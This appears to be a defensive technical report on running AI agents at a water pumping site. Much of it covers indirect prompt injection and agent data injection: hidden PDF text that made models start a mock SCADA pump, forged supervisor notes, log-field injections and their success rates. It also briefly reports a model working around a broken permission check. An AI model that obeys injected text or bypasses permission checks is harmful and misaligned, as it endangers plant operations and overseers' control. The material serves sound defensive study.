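On 18 November 2025, a widespread outage at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many online services, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude. According to Cloudflare, the failure started at 11:20 UTC. Most traffic had recovered by 14:30, over three hours later, and all systems were working normally by 17:06, almost six hours after the failure began.

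At the pumping site, an outage of that length would be an inconvenience as long as the PLC kept its own rule for starting the pumps. If the owner had removed the rule and left the decision to the agent, a tank at 2.3 metres that fell by 20 centimetres an hour would drop to about 1.15 metres after almost six hours, and the low-level alarm would have sounded at 1.5 metres. A contract with a second model provider might not have helped, because two competing services failed for the same reason.

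Problems can also occur when the service returns after an outage. If the agent's software saves failed requests and resends them, the model would choose a tank level based on readings that are hours old. The software should discard old requests and take new readings.

A plant can predict when a model will be withdrawn if the provider announces a date, but providers withdraw models often by a plant's standards. OpenAI's documentation names several model versions from April 2025, while NIST expects OT components to last 10 to 15 years. An owner would therefore replace the model many times during the life of one PLC. A provider can also retire an entire interface, as OpenAI did with its video service in September 2026.

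Unannounced changes to a model are harder to manage. Some model names, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, include a date that identifies a particular version. Others, such as gpt-6-astra, do not, and the owner needs to ask whether the provider can change the model behind the name. To check for changes, the owner can keep a few dozen past situations with a range of acceptable answers for each, and run them through the model weekly and before any planned change. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise setting thresholds at which a plant goes back to its non-AI system. At the pumping site, a failed check could switch off the agent's write access until an engineer has looked at the results.

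Usage limits tend to matter most during a plant disturbance, when many alarms arrive at once. Suppose the account allows 60 requests a minute and the agent normally makes 60 a day. If a brief power failure produces 200 alarms in five minutes and each alarm takes three requests, the agent needs 600 requests. These would take ten minutes, by which time the earliest readings would be out of date. Grouping the alarms into one question would avoid most of this delay. The owner should also give the agent its own allowance, so that heavy office use cannot exhaust it.

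A provider can also block a single customer. OpenAI uses the safety signals in its new system to help decide whether to take enforcement action. If a provider suspended the plant's account by mistake, the plant would lose access to the model just as it would if a data centre failed, but the provider's public status page would show no problem.

### Isolation plans

A plant may have to cut its connections, for example after an intruder breaks into the office network or a supplier's systems. NCSC recommends a regularly tested isolation plan and describes three strategies.

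Site isolation removes every external connection by unplugging cables or changing network rules. It suits sites with limited security controls or a flat network, where any machine can reach any other. An agent that relies on a remote model stops working, as it does in island mode.

Application- or service-specific isolation cuts only the affected services and routes. If an intruder has compromised the pumping site's remote-access contractor, the operators can revoke the contractor's access and leave the agent running. If the problem is at the model provider or a gateway in front of it, they cut the agent's connection and leave everything else connected. This strategy is the most likely to keep the agent running, but it requires the operators to know which service the intruder has reached. Until they know, it is hard to justify keeping an agent with write access online.

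The third strategy isolates the site but keeps hardware-enforced data flows, such as telemetry leaving through a data diode. An agent inside the plant would fail because its model's replies could not return through the diode. An agent on the office network could still read the exported data and consult its hosted model, provided that network was still safe to use, but its user would have to phone the control room with any advice. The pumping site could use this strategy only if it replaced the firewall link to its historian copy with a diode.

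The NCSC allows some data flows to stay open during a large-scale isolation, especially if losing them would create unsafe conditions or affect the whole country. If a plant has to request this exemption for its agent, it has let the agent become essential. The owner should identify that dependence earlier, in the business case for the connection.

### Conventional automation and manual operation

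CISA and ASD's ACSC call for every AI-enabled process to have a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control. If the pumping site loses the agent, the PLCs keep running their programs and the operators still have their usual screens. If the SCADA server is also lost, the PLCs run without central supervision. If the PLCs fail too, staff have to drive to the well field and the hilltop, read the tank level on site and start the pumps by hand.

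How long people could run a plant manually is uncertain. The SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training, asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could run safely in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Fifteen percent said they were fully capable and 34% said partially, while 40% did not know (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*). The OT Cyber Coalition cites the survey in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report that argues for putting resilience at the centre of US policy on AI security (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*).

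In a separate SANS survey about a full compromise of office IT, senior executives were more confident. None expected production to stop. 38% expected to run indefinitely on isolated control systems, and 62% expected to manage for a time on manual controls. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, cautions that the two groups answered different questions and that SANS does not give the number of executives. Seven vendors, several of which sell industrial monitoring tools, sponsored the research. The answers are also self-assessments, so even the 15% may include plants that have never tried.

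Forty-eight hours is short compared with some real disruptions. Hinton reports that 31% of ransomware incidents in the survey stopped a facility or system for eight to 30 days, and another 11% for one to three months. Yet only 29% of organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% have never formally tested them. An older SANS survey, from 2023, found that 56% had a documented and exercised plan for reduced or manual operation. Having such a plan is much easier than running by hand for two days, so comparing the two surveys does not show a decline.

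Losing a model provider is far milder than the event SANS asked about, because the SCADA system continues to work. But CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. If an agent takes over the overnight adjustments at the pumping site, for example, newer operators may never learn why the level goes up before breakfast. Many plants already depend on a few people. In the SANS survey, 68% said that losing one or two key employees would delay their response or put it at severe risk, according to Hinton.

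Regular practice can limit this loss. The owner could switch the agent off for one week each quarter and have the operators choose the pumping levels themselves. In a separate exercise, the owner should take the SCADA server out of use for a few hours, with staff at both ends of the pipeline. Zorz reports that only 58% of the executives' tabletop exercises require plant managers and frontline operators to attend, compared with 83% for office IT security staff, although the operators would have to run the pumps.

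## How instructions can reach an agent through process data

People who only write text that the agent later reads need the least access of anyone who can shape a model's reply. At the pumping site, this text could be an operator's note, the name of a flow meter or a line in a supplier's manual. Influencing the agent this way is called indirect prompt injection. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines it as instructions in outside content influencing the agent, although the source of that content has no authority to direct it. The attacker doesn't have to be connected when the agent reads the text during ordinary work for somebody else.

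### Why a model has no firm boundary between data and instructions

Conventional software keeps commands and data apart. A Modbus message, for example, has one field for the function and others for addresses and values. Function 5 switches an output on or off, but a PLC processes a 5 in the value field only as data.

Systems that mix data and commands have a long history of trouble. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares language models to the old telephone network, which carried control tones on the same line as callers' voices, so people could operate the switches by whistling. The problem ended when a new standard in the 1980s moved the control commands to a separate channel.

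A language model has no such second channel. The agent's software joins the standing instructions, the user's question and the plant data into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts which token comes next. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at NCSC, contrasts this with SQL, the language of many databases. Attackers used to type fragments of SQL into web forms, and badly written websites ran them as commands. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which mark the user's input as data so that the database never runs it. Prompt injection may never have an equally complete remedy, because the model itself does not distinguish instructions from data.

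Developers can label tool results as data and train a model to prioritize the user's instructions. Both measures make the model less likely to follow an instruction that appears in the data, but neither guarantees that it won't. David C therefore calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using its privileges on their behalf.

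The same article recommends that while a model handles text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party. If the pumping site's agent reads a contractor's notes, it should be able to do only what the contractor could. To apply this rule, an owner has to know who can write each item the agent reads.

### Numbers and text

PLCs commonly store a reading as a 16-bit number, which has 65,536 possible values. If the scale for the tank runs from 0 to 5 metres, each value represents a level in that range. An attacker who controls the reading can make an almost empty tank look full but cannot include a request in the reading.

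An engineer could test how the agent responds to every possible tank level, but not to every possible text description. A 64-character description that uses the 95 printable ASCII characters has 95⁶⁴ possible contents, a number with 127 digits.

Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) tried both kinds of access in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*. A program tracked electricity demand in Germany and adjusted generation, while a language model explained each decision. When the researchers added 600 megawatts to ten successive demand readings, none of the 30 explanations from three models questioned the figures. In a separate test, they put text in a field attached to the readings. The text steered what the models wrote, and all three could be made to disclose data this way.

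The test with false numbers used older models and only one size of error, and the prompt told the models to ignore the mathematics. A model instructed to look for odd readings might have done better. The difference between the two kinds of access would remain even then, because a false number can't contain a request for data.

The fields that hold text aren't always obvious. A PLC can store a string of characters across several registers, so a tag in a long list of numbers may contain words. Software may also turn numbers into words before the model receives them. In the robot that *RIPA* (2026) describes, a program converts 360 laser distance readings into a short description of the surroundings and inserts it into the model's instructions. The attacker changes the description by falsifying the readings, without editing the text directly. If such a program uses fixed wording, false readings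 can select the wrong description but cannot add a new sentence.

An attacker could in principle encode words as character codes in a long series of numbers. The attacker would have to control the whole series, and the model would have to decode it.

### Who can write what an agent reads

At the pumping site, numeric values come from the sensors and PLCs in the control zone. An intruder on the control zone's network may be able to forge those values.

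Engineers write tag names and descriptions, usually at the engineering workstation. Contractors building the plant often supply them in a spreadsheet. SCADA software tends to limit the length and characters of a name, but a description can be any sentence. Agents may also write names and descriptions, so one agent could write text that another reads. *AI Security, Exploring DevOps use cases with an eye for security* (2026), a presentation from AVEVA, which makes the PI historian, lists updating tag settings among the uses of a connected agent.

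Names and descriptions can affect an agent before it reads any values, because agents often begin by listing what is available. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) gives an example from a door-access database. A file description on the tool server contained an instruction. When a user asked for everyone with access to door C, the agent wrote a query for every door except C and reported that it had completed the task.

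An engineer writes the fixed wording of an alarm message, and the SCADA server may insert a device name or a value when the alarm occurs. The person who installs a device normally chooses its name, but many laptops and cameras announce their own names when they join a network, so a visitor who plugs in a laptop might add text to the site's equipment list. Operators also type shift notes as free text.

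Event logs are more exposed because they record what strangers attempt. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists the fields that a remote attacker can fill without credentials, including attempted user names, requested web addresses and browser names. If someone fails to log in to the pumping site's remote-access server, the log may include whatever they typed as a user name, so an accurate entry can contain text written by a stranger.

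Maintenance records originate mostly on the office network, where technicians, contractors and clerks add to them. At a water utility, they may also include text copied from a customer's complaint about low pressure. Suppliers write manuals and safety data sheets outside the plant. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) hid instructions in synthetic maintenance records and supplier documents, including technicians' notes and data sheets. Models often carried the instructed changes into the work orders and safety summaries they produced.

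Anyone who knows an engineer's email address can send them an attachment with hidden instructions. *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* (veganmosfet, 2025) demonstrated this risk with Claude on an engineer's workstation that also had a tool server for SCADA. The user asked Claude to summarize a PDF attachment, which contained an instruction in white text on a white background. Claude wrote the summary and also called the tool that started a pump. No confirmation appeared because the engineer in the scenario had earlier chosen to accept all such calls. The SCADA system was a mock-up, and the tool server had no bug.

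The table shows who could write to each source at the pumping site:

| Source | Who can write to it | From which zone | Free text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric values | Sensors and PLCs, or an intruder on their network | Control | No |
| Tag names | Engineers, contractors | Engineering | Short, with limited characters |
| Tag descriptions | Engineers, contractors, agents that edit tag settings | Engineering | Yes |
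| Alarm messages | Engineers, plus devices whose names or values the server inserts | Engineering, SCADA, control | Partly |
| Operator notes | Operators, supervisors | SCADA | Yes |
| Device names | Installers, technicians, anyone who connects a device | Any zone with devices | Yes, usually short |
| Event logs | Software, with some fields that strangers fill | DMZ, office, internet | Partly |
| Maintenance records | Technicians, contractors, clerks, sometimes customers | Office network or outside | Yes |
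| Vendor manuals | Suppliers, or anyone who alters a copy | Outside the plant | Yes |
| Email | Anyone | Outside the plant | Yes |

An agent usually has text from several of these sources in its context at once. Under the rule David C recommends, the agent should have no more rights than the least privileged writer of any of that text. For example, an agent that reads both operators' notes and outside email should have no more rights over the pumps than a stranger has. Splitting the work between two agents helps, provided the one that reads email cannot pass free text to the one that can change a pumping level.

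### Injected instructions and false data

Suppose the agent wrongly raises the starting level from 2 to 2.5 metres. It may have read a sentence that told it to, or a false level that showed the tank draining quickly. An investigator can tell these apart by asking whether the action would have been right if everything the agent read had been true. An action based on the false level passes this test, since the agent did its job properly on wrong facts. Obeying the injected sentence does not, because whoever wrote it had no authority over the agent.

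False data can redirect an agent's action even when it contains no instruction. *SPA* (2026) gives the example of an agent that follows the user's plan exactly but sends a payment to an account number that the attacker supplied. In a plant, an engineer might ask the agent to apply the manufacturer's pressure limit, and the agent would apply a wrong limit from an altered manual.

Some attacks fall between the two. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, studied agents that diagnose faults in data-centre software. The researchers sent requests that caused errors, and the software copied parts of those requests into its logs. The copied text offered a plausible but false cause and a repair that would weaken security. Agents that usually treated explicit commands in the logs as suspicious accepted this text as a diagnosis. In one case, the agent added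 the exact version of the server software, a detail the attacker had not supplied and that would make the false diagnosis more convincing to a human reviewer.

Owners need different protections against false data than against injected instructions. Better training to ignore stray instructions won't help, because false data contains none. A second agent that reviews the first adds little if both read the same false tank level.

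Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, measured this problem in a simulated power grid. A program checked each request to let solar plants export more power, but it relied on the same readings as the requester. When an attacker falsified the solar plants' data, the program approved 95% of unsafe requests. A check that also used separate customer meters approved 3.1% of them, but it rejected 22% of safe requests in a test where every request was close to the voltage limit.

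The pumping site could do something similar with a pressure gauge at the base of the tank. Each metre of water adds about 9.8 kilopascals, so a level of 2.3 metres should produce about 23 kilopascals. If the level sensor shows 4 metres while the gauge shows 23 kilopascals, one of them is wrong and the agent should leave the pumps alone. The gauge helps only if the attacker doesn't also control the path its signal takes.

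### Agent data injection

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes a form of indirect prompt injection in which false data looks as if it came from a trusted source. The paper divides the data an agent reads into two parts. The tool or the agent's software generates the trusted part, such as the sender of an email or the name of the tool that returned a result. Outsiders can write the untrusted part, such as the body of the email.

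If *I* stands for the instructions, *T* for trusted data, *U* for untrusted data and *A* for the attacker's text, a simplified version of their definitions is:

```
Instruction injection:   model(I, T, U + A)  ≈  model(I + A, T, U)
Agent data injection:    model(I, T, U + A)  ≈  model(I, T + A, U)
```

Both lines have the same left-hand side because the attacker can write only in the untrusted part. The model behaves almost as if the attacker's text had been in its instructions, in the case of instruction injection, or almost as if the trusted tool had supplied it, in the case of agent data injection.

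Structured data uses punctuation to mark where one field or record ends and the next begins. Ordinary software applies exact rules to this punctuation, but a model infers the structure from the general appearance of the text. It can therefore treat a passage inside one record as a separate record, even when the punctuation is slightly wrong.

Choi and colleagues attacked widely used agents this way. In one attack, a stranger's comment on a software project appeared to come from the project's maintainer. The user had asked the agent to apply the maintainer's fix, so the agent ran the stranger's command. In another, the description of a proposed code change contained a forged tool result that showed harmless code. The agent reviewed that code and then merged the actual change, which was malicious. The agents asked the user for approval before acting, but their explanations repeated the same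 mistake.

Suppose the agent at the pumping site is allowed to change the pumping level when a shift note from the supervisor requests it. A contractor writes a note whose second half looks like a new entry under the supervisor's name, requesting a change. The historian stores the text as a single note by the contractor, but the model mistakes the second half for a separate note by the supervisor. The agent then follows its rule and makes a change that no supervisor requested.

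Defences against injected instructions mostly miss data injection. A filter that searches for commands may find none in the injected data, and a check on whether the agent's action fits the user's request will approve the action. In the researchers' tests, an agent that almost never followed injected instructions was still misled by about half of the data injections.

Adding random labels to field names helped because the attacker could not predict the labels. They did not stop forged entries from being counted when the agent totaled a whole list, so a forged pump fault could still distort a monthly count. Strictly tracking where each value came from stopped every attack in the test, but reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

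The owner has a simpler option for handling the supervisor's note. The tool server still has the original record, which lists the contractor as the author. Ordinary code can compare the author field with a list of supervisors before it allows a change to the pumping level, and this check doesn't depend on how the model interprets the note.

### A sentence's path through the pumping site

Suppose the pumping site's owner wants to test safely whether text from a low-trust system can affect the planner's agent on the office network. The agent reads the historian copy in the DMZ and can open work orders. A contractor who services the flow meter at the well field has a password for the meter's settings page, but no account on the SCADA server or in the maintenance system.

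With the owner's agreement, the contractor uses the meter's description field to ask any AI assistant that reads it to book an inspection of the strainer. That night the flow drops briefly, and the SCADA server raises an alarm. The alarm template inserts the meter's description into the message, so the alarm contains the contractor's request.

The historian stores the message and copies it to the DMZ a few seconds later. In the morning, the planner asks the agent to summarise the night's alarms. The tool server returns 12 alarms, including this message, and the model receives its text as part of the context. If the model follows it, the agent opens a work order, which the maintenance system accepts because the agent's account has permission to open them. A technician then drives to the well field and finds that the strainer doesn't need cleaning.

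The contractor could not have opened the work order directly. The agent could, and the sentence borrowed its privileges. This needed three conditions:

- a text field that someone with low privileges can write to;
- an agent that reads the field;
- a tool with which the agent can act.

The model must also follow the sentence, and whether it does depends on the model and the wording. The owner can't reliably control this but can remove any of the three conditions. The SCADA server could use its own name for the meter instead of the description stored in the device. The tool server could return alarm codes and times without the message text. Or the agent could draft the work order and leave the planner to submit it.

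Even when an agent has no tools, injected text can affect its answer and mislead people who trust it. Pandey and Bhujang tested one model, GPT-4o mini, which had no tools and only reported on security logs. Injected text sometimes led it to omit or play down an attack in its summary. If a summary at the pumping site left out an alarm, a planner who relied on it wouldn't send anyone to investigate.

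If the planner's agent could also change the pumping level, a different sentence in the same field could lead to a command to the pump PLC.

### Why firewalls and data diodes let the text through

Every component that handled the sentence worked correctly. The meter accepted a valid password, and the alarm reported a real drop in flow. The firewall lets the historian send records to its copy, and this was a genuine record from the right machine on the right port.

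A firewall that can parse the database protocol would still let the text through, because it is a valid message in a field meant for messages. The firewall could search for suspicious phrases, but David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden wording, since an attacker can rephrase a request in endless ways. Such a filter might also delete an operator's legitimate note, because people often write instructions to each other in shift notes.

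Replacing the firewall with a data diode would not stop an instruction written into an alarm, because the owner intends alarms to travel outwards. CISA and ASD's ACSC name prompt injection as a risk of AI in OT. Following their advice to push data out of the OT network to AI systems limits what a misled agent can reach, but the exported records would still contain the instruction.

The diode prevents the office agent from sending a command back through it. This protects the pumps, but the maintenance system remains exposed to whatever the agent does there. The pumps lose this protection if the agent has a separate connection into the SCADA zone, because the text can leave through the diode and the command can return through that connection.

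A boundary device could block the sentence by allowing only coded alarms and numbers through. The planner would then lose the free-text explanations that make many alarms understandable.

### Whether people who can write plant data already have control

For several rows of the table, anyone able to write the data can already do worse than mislead an agent. An intruder who can forge values on the control network can probably also send commands to the PLCs. An engineer who writes tag descriptions can usually load a new PLC program, and so has no need to hide a request in a description. An agent adds little to the danger from either, although it could make their actions harder to trace.

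The objection fails for fields that people can fill without any control over equipment, such as the user name in a failed login, the customer's words in a complaint, the supplier's manual and the email. The contractor in the flow-meter example had a valid password, but only for one meter. For operators' notes, the risk depends on the agent's rights. Operators can already start pumps, so a note gives them nothing new if the agent has the same rights as they do. If the agent can also edit alarm limits or PLC programs, a note could lead to changes that its writer has no permission to make.

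An outsider can get text into the logs without knowing in advance which fields are recorded. Pasquini and colleagues had a program try every input it could find on a simulated social network, without inside knowledge or an administrator's password. Its 120 requests put its text into 29 log records. They write that this kind of attack requires an agent that reads the logs, an interface that the public can use, and at least one log entry that includes something entered there. A water utility with an online complaint form or an internet-facing login page could meet all three conditions.

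Most of this evidence comes from office software and simulations. Control networks have fewer public interfaces, and many of their records contain only numbers and fixed messages. If an agent reads only tank levels and alarm codes, an outsider has very little opportunity to insert instructions. That opportunity grows when the owner also gives the agent maintenance records, manuals and email so that it can answer more fully.

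## What injection tests have found

Researchers have tested indirect prompt injection on simulated pumps, security logs, maintenance records and office work. Each test counts a different outcome as success, such as a pump starting, a summary omitting an attack, or a work order containing a wrong value. The success rates are therefore not directly comparable.

### Pumps in simulated SCADA systems

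In a July 2025 test by veganmosfet, a PDF led Claude Sonnet 4 to start a pump. The model ran in the free version of Claude Desktop, with an open-source tool server for Siemens's WinCC V8. The PDF's visible text asked for a salary review, but the file also contained a hidden sentence. That sentence was encoded, so a filter that searched for the word "pump" would have missed it.

Because the user had switched off confirmation, the test does not show how often people who had asked only for a summary would refuse a request to write a tag. The published result is also a single success, with no count of attempts.

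In *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections* (November 2025), veganmosfet tested six models with a small purpose-built agent that could fetch web pages and use a mock SCADA system with a pump, a flow reading, a tank level and an alarm. When the user asked for a web page that contained invisible text, all six models switched on the pump.

| Model | Size | Injected text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion parameters, on a local computer | First version |
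| Qwen3-Coder | 30 billion | First version |
| gpt-oss | 120 billion | First version |
| MiniMax-M2 | 230 billion | First version |
| GPT-4o | Not public | Rewritten for this model |
| GPT-5 | Not public | Rewritten again, with more effort |

The model had standing instructions to prefer read-only commands unless the user explicitly asked for something else. The description of the write tool also included a warning that the tool controlled real equipment. Neither the instructions nor the warning prevented the write, and the agent had no permission checks, so any tool call the model produced took effect.

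veganmosfet gives no success rates. Suppose each new wording had only a 5% chance of working. Someone who tried 50 wordings would still have a 92% chance of finding at least one that worked, if the attempts were independent. One success per model is therefore compatible with a model that resists nearly everything. But an attacker with access to the same model can also rehearse in private and send only the wording that worked.

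An injection attack on a real plant would be harder to prepare. The hidden text in these tests named the pump's tag, which the writer knew from having built the mock-up. An outside attacker would have to guess the tag or get the agent to look it up.

A later test, *Prompt Injection 101 with n8n* by veganmosfet, used the same mock SCADA system with n8n, a platform for building automated workflows from connected blocks. A plain instruction on the web page to start the pump failed because the model GLM-4.6 reported it to the user and asked whether to go ahead. An adapted text worked on GPT-4o and most of the open models. Only a more elaborate attack spread over two web pages worked on GPT-5. This test also reports no success rates.

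The two-page attack worked only because the agent could open an address the attacker had chosen. An agent limited to an approved list of addresses could not have fetched the second page.

All three tests delivered the instruction through office or web content, not through a tag description, an alarm or an operator's note. An engineer who connects email and SCADA tools to one chat program creates the same conditions, but the tests provide little evidence about an agent that reads only plant records.

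### Security logs

In May 2026, Pandey and Bhujang measured how often injections succeeded in log entries, which resemble alarm records more closely than web pages do. For each condition, they generated 200 entries, 120 describing attacks and 80 harmless. They added injected text to one field of each attack entry, choosing among fields that an outsider could fill.

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either classified the entries, summarised them or recommended a response. An injection succeeded if the model classified an attack as harmless, omitted or downplayed it in a summary, or advised taking no action.

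The researchers tried four kinds of injected text. Direct commands to disregard earlier instructions never worked in classification and worked at most 15% of the time in summaries. Commands made to look encoded never worked. False claims of authority and text that imitated the log's own formatting were much more effective.

They also compared four defence modes. The first had no defence. The second labelled each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted. The third kept the labels and added a filter for suspicious keywords, and the fourth replaced that filter with a fixed set of permitted outputs.

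An attacker can choose the kind of text that works best, so the highest success rate in each condition is more useful than the average:

| Defence | Classifying | Summarising | Recommending a response | Average of all texts and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% | 26.6% |
| Labels | 17% | 75% | 37% | 17.3% |
| Labels and keyword filter | 22% | 35% | 21% | 13.2% |
| Labels and fixed outputs | 33% | 38% | 20% | 11.8% |

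Fixed outputs have the lowest average, but they did worse than labels alone against the best attack on classification. Pandey and Bhujang attribute this to the defence acting after the model has read the false claim of authority, so the claim can still affect which of the few available labels the model chooses. Each of the main rates has a margin of error of about seven to nine percentage points, so the difference between 35% and 38% in the summaries is too small to be meaningful.

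Summarising was the most vulnerable task. With no defence, text that imitated the log's formatting succeeded 96% of the time. The model left the attacks out, played them down or concluded that nobody needed to act, but it never explicitly called them harmless. A monitor that looked only for wrong labels would have missed nearly all of these failures.

At the pumping site, a screen showing the original alarm list beside the agent's summary would at least let the planner see that the summary covers 11 of the 12 alarms.

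Pandey and Bhujang also wrote a program that used earlier studies to predict the results. It predicted that direct commands would succeed in 92% of classifications with no defence, but none succeeded. Success rates from older models can therefore be badly out of date, and in this case they overstated the risk.

The model had no tools, so the study could not test whether an injected log entry leads to a command. The logs were also synthetic. Real logs cut off long fields and add vendor-specific fields, and either difference could help or hinder an attack.

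### Maintenance records and supplier documents

A November 2026 study by Watson and colleagues tested five models on six kinds of industrial document. Injections succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%). In the task closest to plant operations, the models turned synthetic sensor logs and technicians' notes into work orders, and 64.0% of the injections succeeded.

The overall figure depends heavily on which models the researchers picked. The attack success rate was between 83.8% and 89.7% for three small open models with seven or eight billion parameters, 55.8% for GPT-4o, and 10.7% for a Claude model. The Claude model appears as Claude 4.6 Sonnet in the paper's list of models and as Claude Sonnet 5 in its results, so the version is uncertain.

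Injected instructions also succeeded more often at the end of the prompt (73.2% of trials) than inside the source document (57.0%). A contractor who writes in a maintenance record can only place them inside the document. Adding them to the end of the prompt requires control over what the agent's software sends to the model, which someone running a dishonest gateway would have.

For work orders, instructions to change a fact succeeded in 97% of trials, instructions to override the task in 58%, and instructions to leave something out in 27%. The Claude model followed at most 5% of the other kinds of instruction across all six tasks, but it accepted 45% of the false facts, while GPT-4o accepted all of them.

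Watson and colleagues suggest that a false correction looks like ordinary content. Maintenance records contain genuine corrections, such as a note that the previous entry gives the wrong bearing size. A model cannot tell from the wording alone whether the writer had the right to make the correction. Watson and colleagues recommend comparing several sources, which for a bearing could mean the parts list and the purchase record.

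The researchers used a program to search each output for signs of the injected text, so it could count a warning that quoted the text as a successful injection. In one trial, the Claude model flagged a confidential reference number as out of place but repeated it in the warning. That was a real leak, but a warning that quotes a false price and rejects it would be a correct response. The researchers also did not check whether the documents were otherwise accurate.

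### A detector for a read-only factory agent

Some defences try to recognise an attack before the model answers. *PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines the model's internal state for signs that a request breaks the agent's rules. One of the test agents, LineMonitor, simulates an assistant for a factory production line whose rules let users read data but not change it.

To set up the detector, the researchers collect 30 pairs of requests, each with one forbidden request and one allowed request. The model processes both, and the detector records its internal state, a long list of numbers, at the end of each. If *h* is that list, the calculation at each layer of the model is:

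```
v      =  average of (h_forbidden − h_allowed) over the 30 pairs
score  =  (h_new · v) / |v|
```

The list *v* points from allowed requests towards forbidden ones, and the score measures how far a new request lies in that direction. The detector combines the scores from the layers that best separate the two kinds of request, and flags the request if the total passes a threshold.

For LineMonitor, which ran on the eight-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1, Wang and colleagues compared PVDetector with four other detectors on five kinds of attack:

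| Detector | Harmless requests flagged | Attacks missed, range over the five kinds |
|---|---|---|
| PVDetector | 3.67% | 0% |
| ProtectAI | 0% | 0–18% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0% | 0–91% |
| DataSentinel | 0% | 50–90% |
| AttentionTracker | 1.33% | 0–79% |

PVDetector missed nothing but raised the most false alarms. At its false-alarm rate, an agent that receives 60 requests a day would have about two harmless ones flagged, and an agent that receives one a minute would have 53 flagged a day. Staff would probably start to ignore the alarms at the higher volume. The researchers started from only 100 forbidden requests for this agent, so the true miss rate for any one kind of attack could still be about 3%.

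The attacks in this test were in the user's own request, so the test does not show whether PVDetector would detect an instruction in an alarm message. The method also needs access to the model's internal state, so the owner could use it with a local open model but not through an ordinary model API.

If the agent's tool server has no write tools or write permission, the detector would mainly help against misleading answers or leaked data.

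### Current frontier models

Most of the models in these tests are old by the standards of late 2026. *FrontierBreach*, a November 2026 benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, covers newer ones. PromptArmor took realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and added attacks based on ones it had found in real products. The attacks aimed to cause harms such as data theft, ransomware and unauthorised changes to systems.

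| Model | Attacks that succeeded | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 51.4% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

Across the 21 models in the original comparison, 34.9% of attacks succeeded. The variation between models matters more to a plant than this average. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra would have cut the success rate by more than three-quarters. A careless choice of model could give the plant an agent that obeys nine attacks in ten. The intervals for the best models overlap, so their exact order is uncertain.

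The developers' own figures are generally lower. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attackers in a test by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were independent, that result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

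In FrontierBreach, the attack success rate against Opus 5 was 10.0%, five times the rate in Gray Swan's test, even though Gray Swan's attackers had 15 attempts. The two tests use different attacks and tasks, so the figures don't contradict each other. PromptArmor, which sells protection against such attacks, argues that other benchmarks rely on simple scenarios and outdated attacks. Anthropic, in turn, has a reason to prefer tests on which its models do well. An owner should plan with the higher figure, because attackers aren't limited to the methods in a developer's test.

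OpenAI's models resist direct injection attacks better than indirect ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports figures OpenAI published in October, in which the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. Its failure rate was therefore 287 times as high for indirect attacks (2.87%) as for direct ones (0.01%). *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) describes the same pattern in GPT-5.6. A low failure rate in a chat window therefore does not predict the failure rate of an agent that reads alarms and manuals.

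Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model on an external test of indirect injection. But Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. A model that resists a strange command in a web page may therefore still believe a note that invokes the shift supervisor. This is a concern for plants because false authority was one of the two kinds of text that worked in Pandey and Bhujang's logs.

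Anthropic's monitoring also found cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around a broken permission check to finish the user's task. These and similar cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs and did not involve an attacker. Even so, a plant should enforce permissions on a machine that the agent cannot reconfigure.

### From one rate to many attempts

A failure rate of 2.87% sounds small, but an agent may read the same injected text many times. If the text sits in an alarm message, the agent reads it again whenever someone asks about that period. Let *p* be the chance of success at each reading and *n* the number of readings:

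```
expected successes               =  n × p
chance of at least one success   =  1 − (1 − p)^n
```

The second formula assumes that the readings are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the chances at the next. With GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%, the formulas give:

| Readings of injected text | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 0.29 | 25% |
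| 30 | 0.86 | 58% |
| 100 | 2.87 | 95% |
| 1,440 | 41.3 | Over 99.9% |

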